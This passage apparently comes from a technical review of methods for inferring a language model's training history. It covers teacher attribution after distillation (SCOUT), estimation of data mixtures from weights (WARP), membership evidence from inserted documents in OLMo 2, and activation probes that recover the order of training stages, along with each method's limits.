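Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* whether a teacher remains identifiable after later training stages. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. These counts capture habits of phrasing, such as Qwen3-8B's frequent "Let me try", without depending on the topic.

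SCOUT then measures the distance between the student's patterns and each candidate's. Some candidates write in a style that is close to everyone's, so it adjusts the distance:

Z = (student's distance from T − other candidates' average distance from T) / σ

Here T is the candidate, and σ is the spread of the other candidates' distances from T. The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher.

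Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models that other groups had built from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten had gone through further training with rewards or self-play, and the other two had also seen more R1 text. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts:

| Method | Mathematics prompts | Conversation prompts |
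|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, with the original base model as reference | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Reference-based, with the already distilled model as reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| SCOUT, with no reference | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |

The second row shows why the choice of reference matters. A reference-based method detects only what changed after the reference checkpoint, so it misses R1's influence if that checkpoint had already learned from R1. SCOUT avoids this problem, but in this test it had to choose from ten candidates that always included R1. In a separate test, adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced SCOUT's accuracy.

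Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public training histories checkpoint by checkpoint. The teacher's patterns appeared when the student was trained on the teacher's text and remained detectable at every later checkpoint, including those after preference optimization and reinforcement learning. This makes it possible to identify the teacher used in an early stage, but not to tell from the patterns whether any later stage took place.

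A second round of SFT can hide the first teacher. The researchers trained students of one teacher on 1,000 responses from another. By the end, SCOUT identified the second teacher for all 18 students. When the researchers removed the second teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified the first teacher for all 18 students at 2% of the way through the second round, but for only 6 at the end, which is no better than guessing. The Qwen3 flagships also had two rounds of SFT with text from different sources, so failing to detect the first source in such a model would not show that the developer never used it.

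There is also a limit that no output-based method can overcome. If two training histories are equally likely beforehand, the chance of telling them apart from a model's outputs is at most

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the histories lead to identical distributions of outputs and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.2, no method can be right more than 60% of the time. For two recipes that end at the same weights, TV is 0.

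### The mixture of training data

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate how much of each kind of data a model trained on from its weights before and after fine-tuning. They first create 15 artificial checkpoints by mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions. At each one, they take labelled examples of every kind of data and calculate

m = ⟨−g, v⟩ / ‖v‖

where g is the gradient of the loss on an example and v points from the artificial checkpoint to the fine-tuned model. A high m means that training on the example would move the model towards its actual destination. The team averages m for each kind of data, and a small neural network converts the averages into proportions. This network learns from other models that the researchers fine-tuned on known mixtures.

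They tested the method on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. The mixtures came from four datasets, each with between 3 and 10 categories, such as news topics or review ratings. The error is the average difference between the estimated and true share of each category:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Test whether individual examples were in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
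| WARP, best version | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The estimates were good for BERT but off by about 10 percentage points per category for GPT-2. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP's best error for GPT-2 was 0.063, little better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares and slightly worse than the 0.059 from testing individual examples.

These experiments were much simpler than the training of a commercial chat model. Each used one stage of training on 5,000 examples, and the researchers could draw samples from the same source as the training data. An outsider would have to guess the sources and then fine-tune many copies of the base model. Huang and colleagues have not tested recipes with several stages, and they question whether a straight line approximates a path through stages with different objectives well.

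The artificial checkpoints also can't be used to recover the order of the stages, because they depend only on the starting and final weights. WARP did better with artificial checkpoints than with real ones, which the team attributes to noise in real training. So its success does not mean it reconstructed the actual training path.

### Evidence that a model saw particular text

A researcher may instead want to know whether a particular document or collection was in the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by rerunning the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair at random. The Allen Institute's own run used the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it was an almost ideal reference.

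When the inserted documents were new to the model and appeared only once in training, they gained more probability than their partners in 85.4% of pairs. But the evidence about any one document was weak. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Training on a collection of documents was much easier to detect, because small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. The same test needed 87 pairs when the reference was the checkpoint from just before mid-training, which is closer to what an outsider would have.

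Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and 89% of the average effect remained. Evidence that a model was trained on a collection can therefore come from well before the last stage. Comparison with a base model may show that the model was trained on the text during post-training, but not whether the text was SFT data or preference data.

Similar text can also produce a false positive. Scientific papers that the researchers did not insert still gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other papers like them. Being in the training data added only another 0.023. An outsider therefore needs comparable documents known to be absent from the training data, which are hard to find when the dataset is undisclosed.

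### The order in which a model learned things

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about training order. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets, one after another, each containing the same kind of questions about famous people with a made-up alias in place of each name. They then asked the model about the aliases and averaged its activations for each dataset. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the exact order of training.

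Probes could tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train them. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to identify which stage an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on new aliases. When they mixed all the data from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

However, the direction reflects more than when the model first learned something. Training on an old dataset again moved that dataset to the most recent position, and training on a dataset for longer also made it look more recent. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the averages were still in the original order, but the probes' accuracy had fallen to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

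Banaei and colleagues found that another possible sign of timing, the increase in a document's probability, can disappear from the final model. Documents inserted early in mid-training initially gained 0.084 in average log-probability per token but kept 21% of that gain. Those inserted near the end gained 0.022, because the learning rate had fallen, but kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018. The researchers could see the difference only because they had 24 checkpoints from within mid-training.

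The activation method might work even when the original training data is unknown. Probes need examples with known stages, and so does fine-tuning a model to name the stage. But an outsider might be able to create such examples by fine-tuning a released chat model on two new datasets, then use the activation direction between them to order older material. This may work because the direction was nearly the same in four separate runs with different data, and the direction between the last two datasets also put the earlier ones in order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest something similar for studying pretraining, but leave it to future work.

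This would still require a good guess about what the model learned in each stage. It would also be harder to interpret than the experiment, in which the six datasets differed mainly in timing. Real stages differ in subject, format and length, and any of these could affect the activations. The same prompt can also appear in more than one stage. For example, Olmo 3's SFT and preference data share 6,735 safety prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, which the developer may not publish. Olmo 3 would be a good test case, since its stages and data are public.

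### Recovering the recipe and explaining the mechanism

None of these methods recovers the sequence of SFT, preference and reinforcement learning stages in a production chat model, though this doesn't rule out a method that could. SCOUT comes closest because it can identify an early teacher after later training, but it does not identify the later stages. Leverage might indicate a stage's type more directly, but measuring it requires the checkpoints from before and after the stage.

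Combining the methods would not reveal the whole recipe. Even if an outsider could identify the teacher, the data mixture and the merge proportions, they would still not know the losses, learning rates or batch order.

Even a complete recipe does not explain where a mechanism came from. Olmo 3's recipe is public, yet researchers still don't know why the model mentioned possible tests less often after DPO. Merge proportions can also be misleading, because a merged model can have a behaviour that neither parent had.

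A recovered fact is more useful as a starting point for an experiment. If detection suggests that a model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, a researcher can train several copies of its base model on R1's responses and several on another teacher's, then look for the mechanism in each copy. If the mechanism appears only in the copies trained on R1's responses, those responses can produce it in that base model. To find out whether they produced it in the released model, the researcher would still need checkpoints from before and after the original training on R1's responses.
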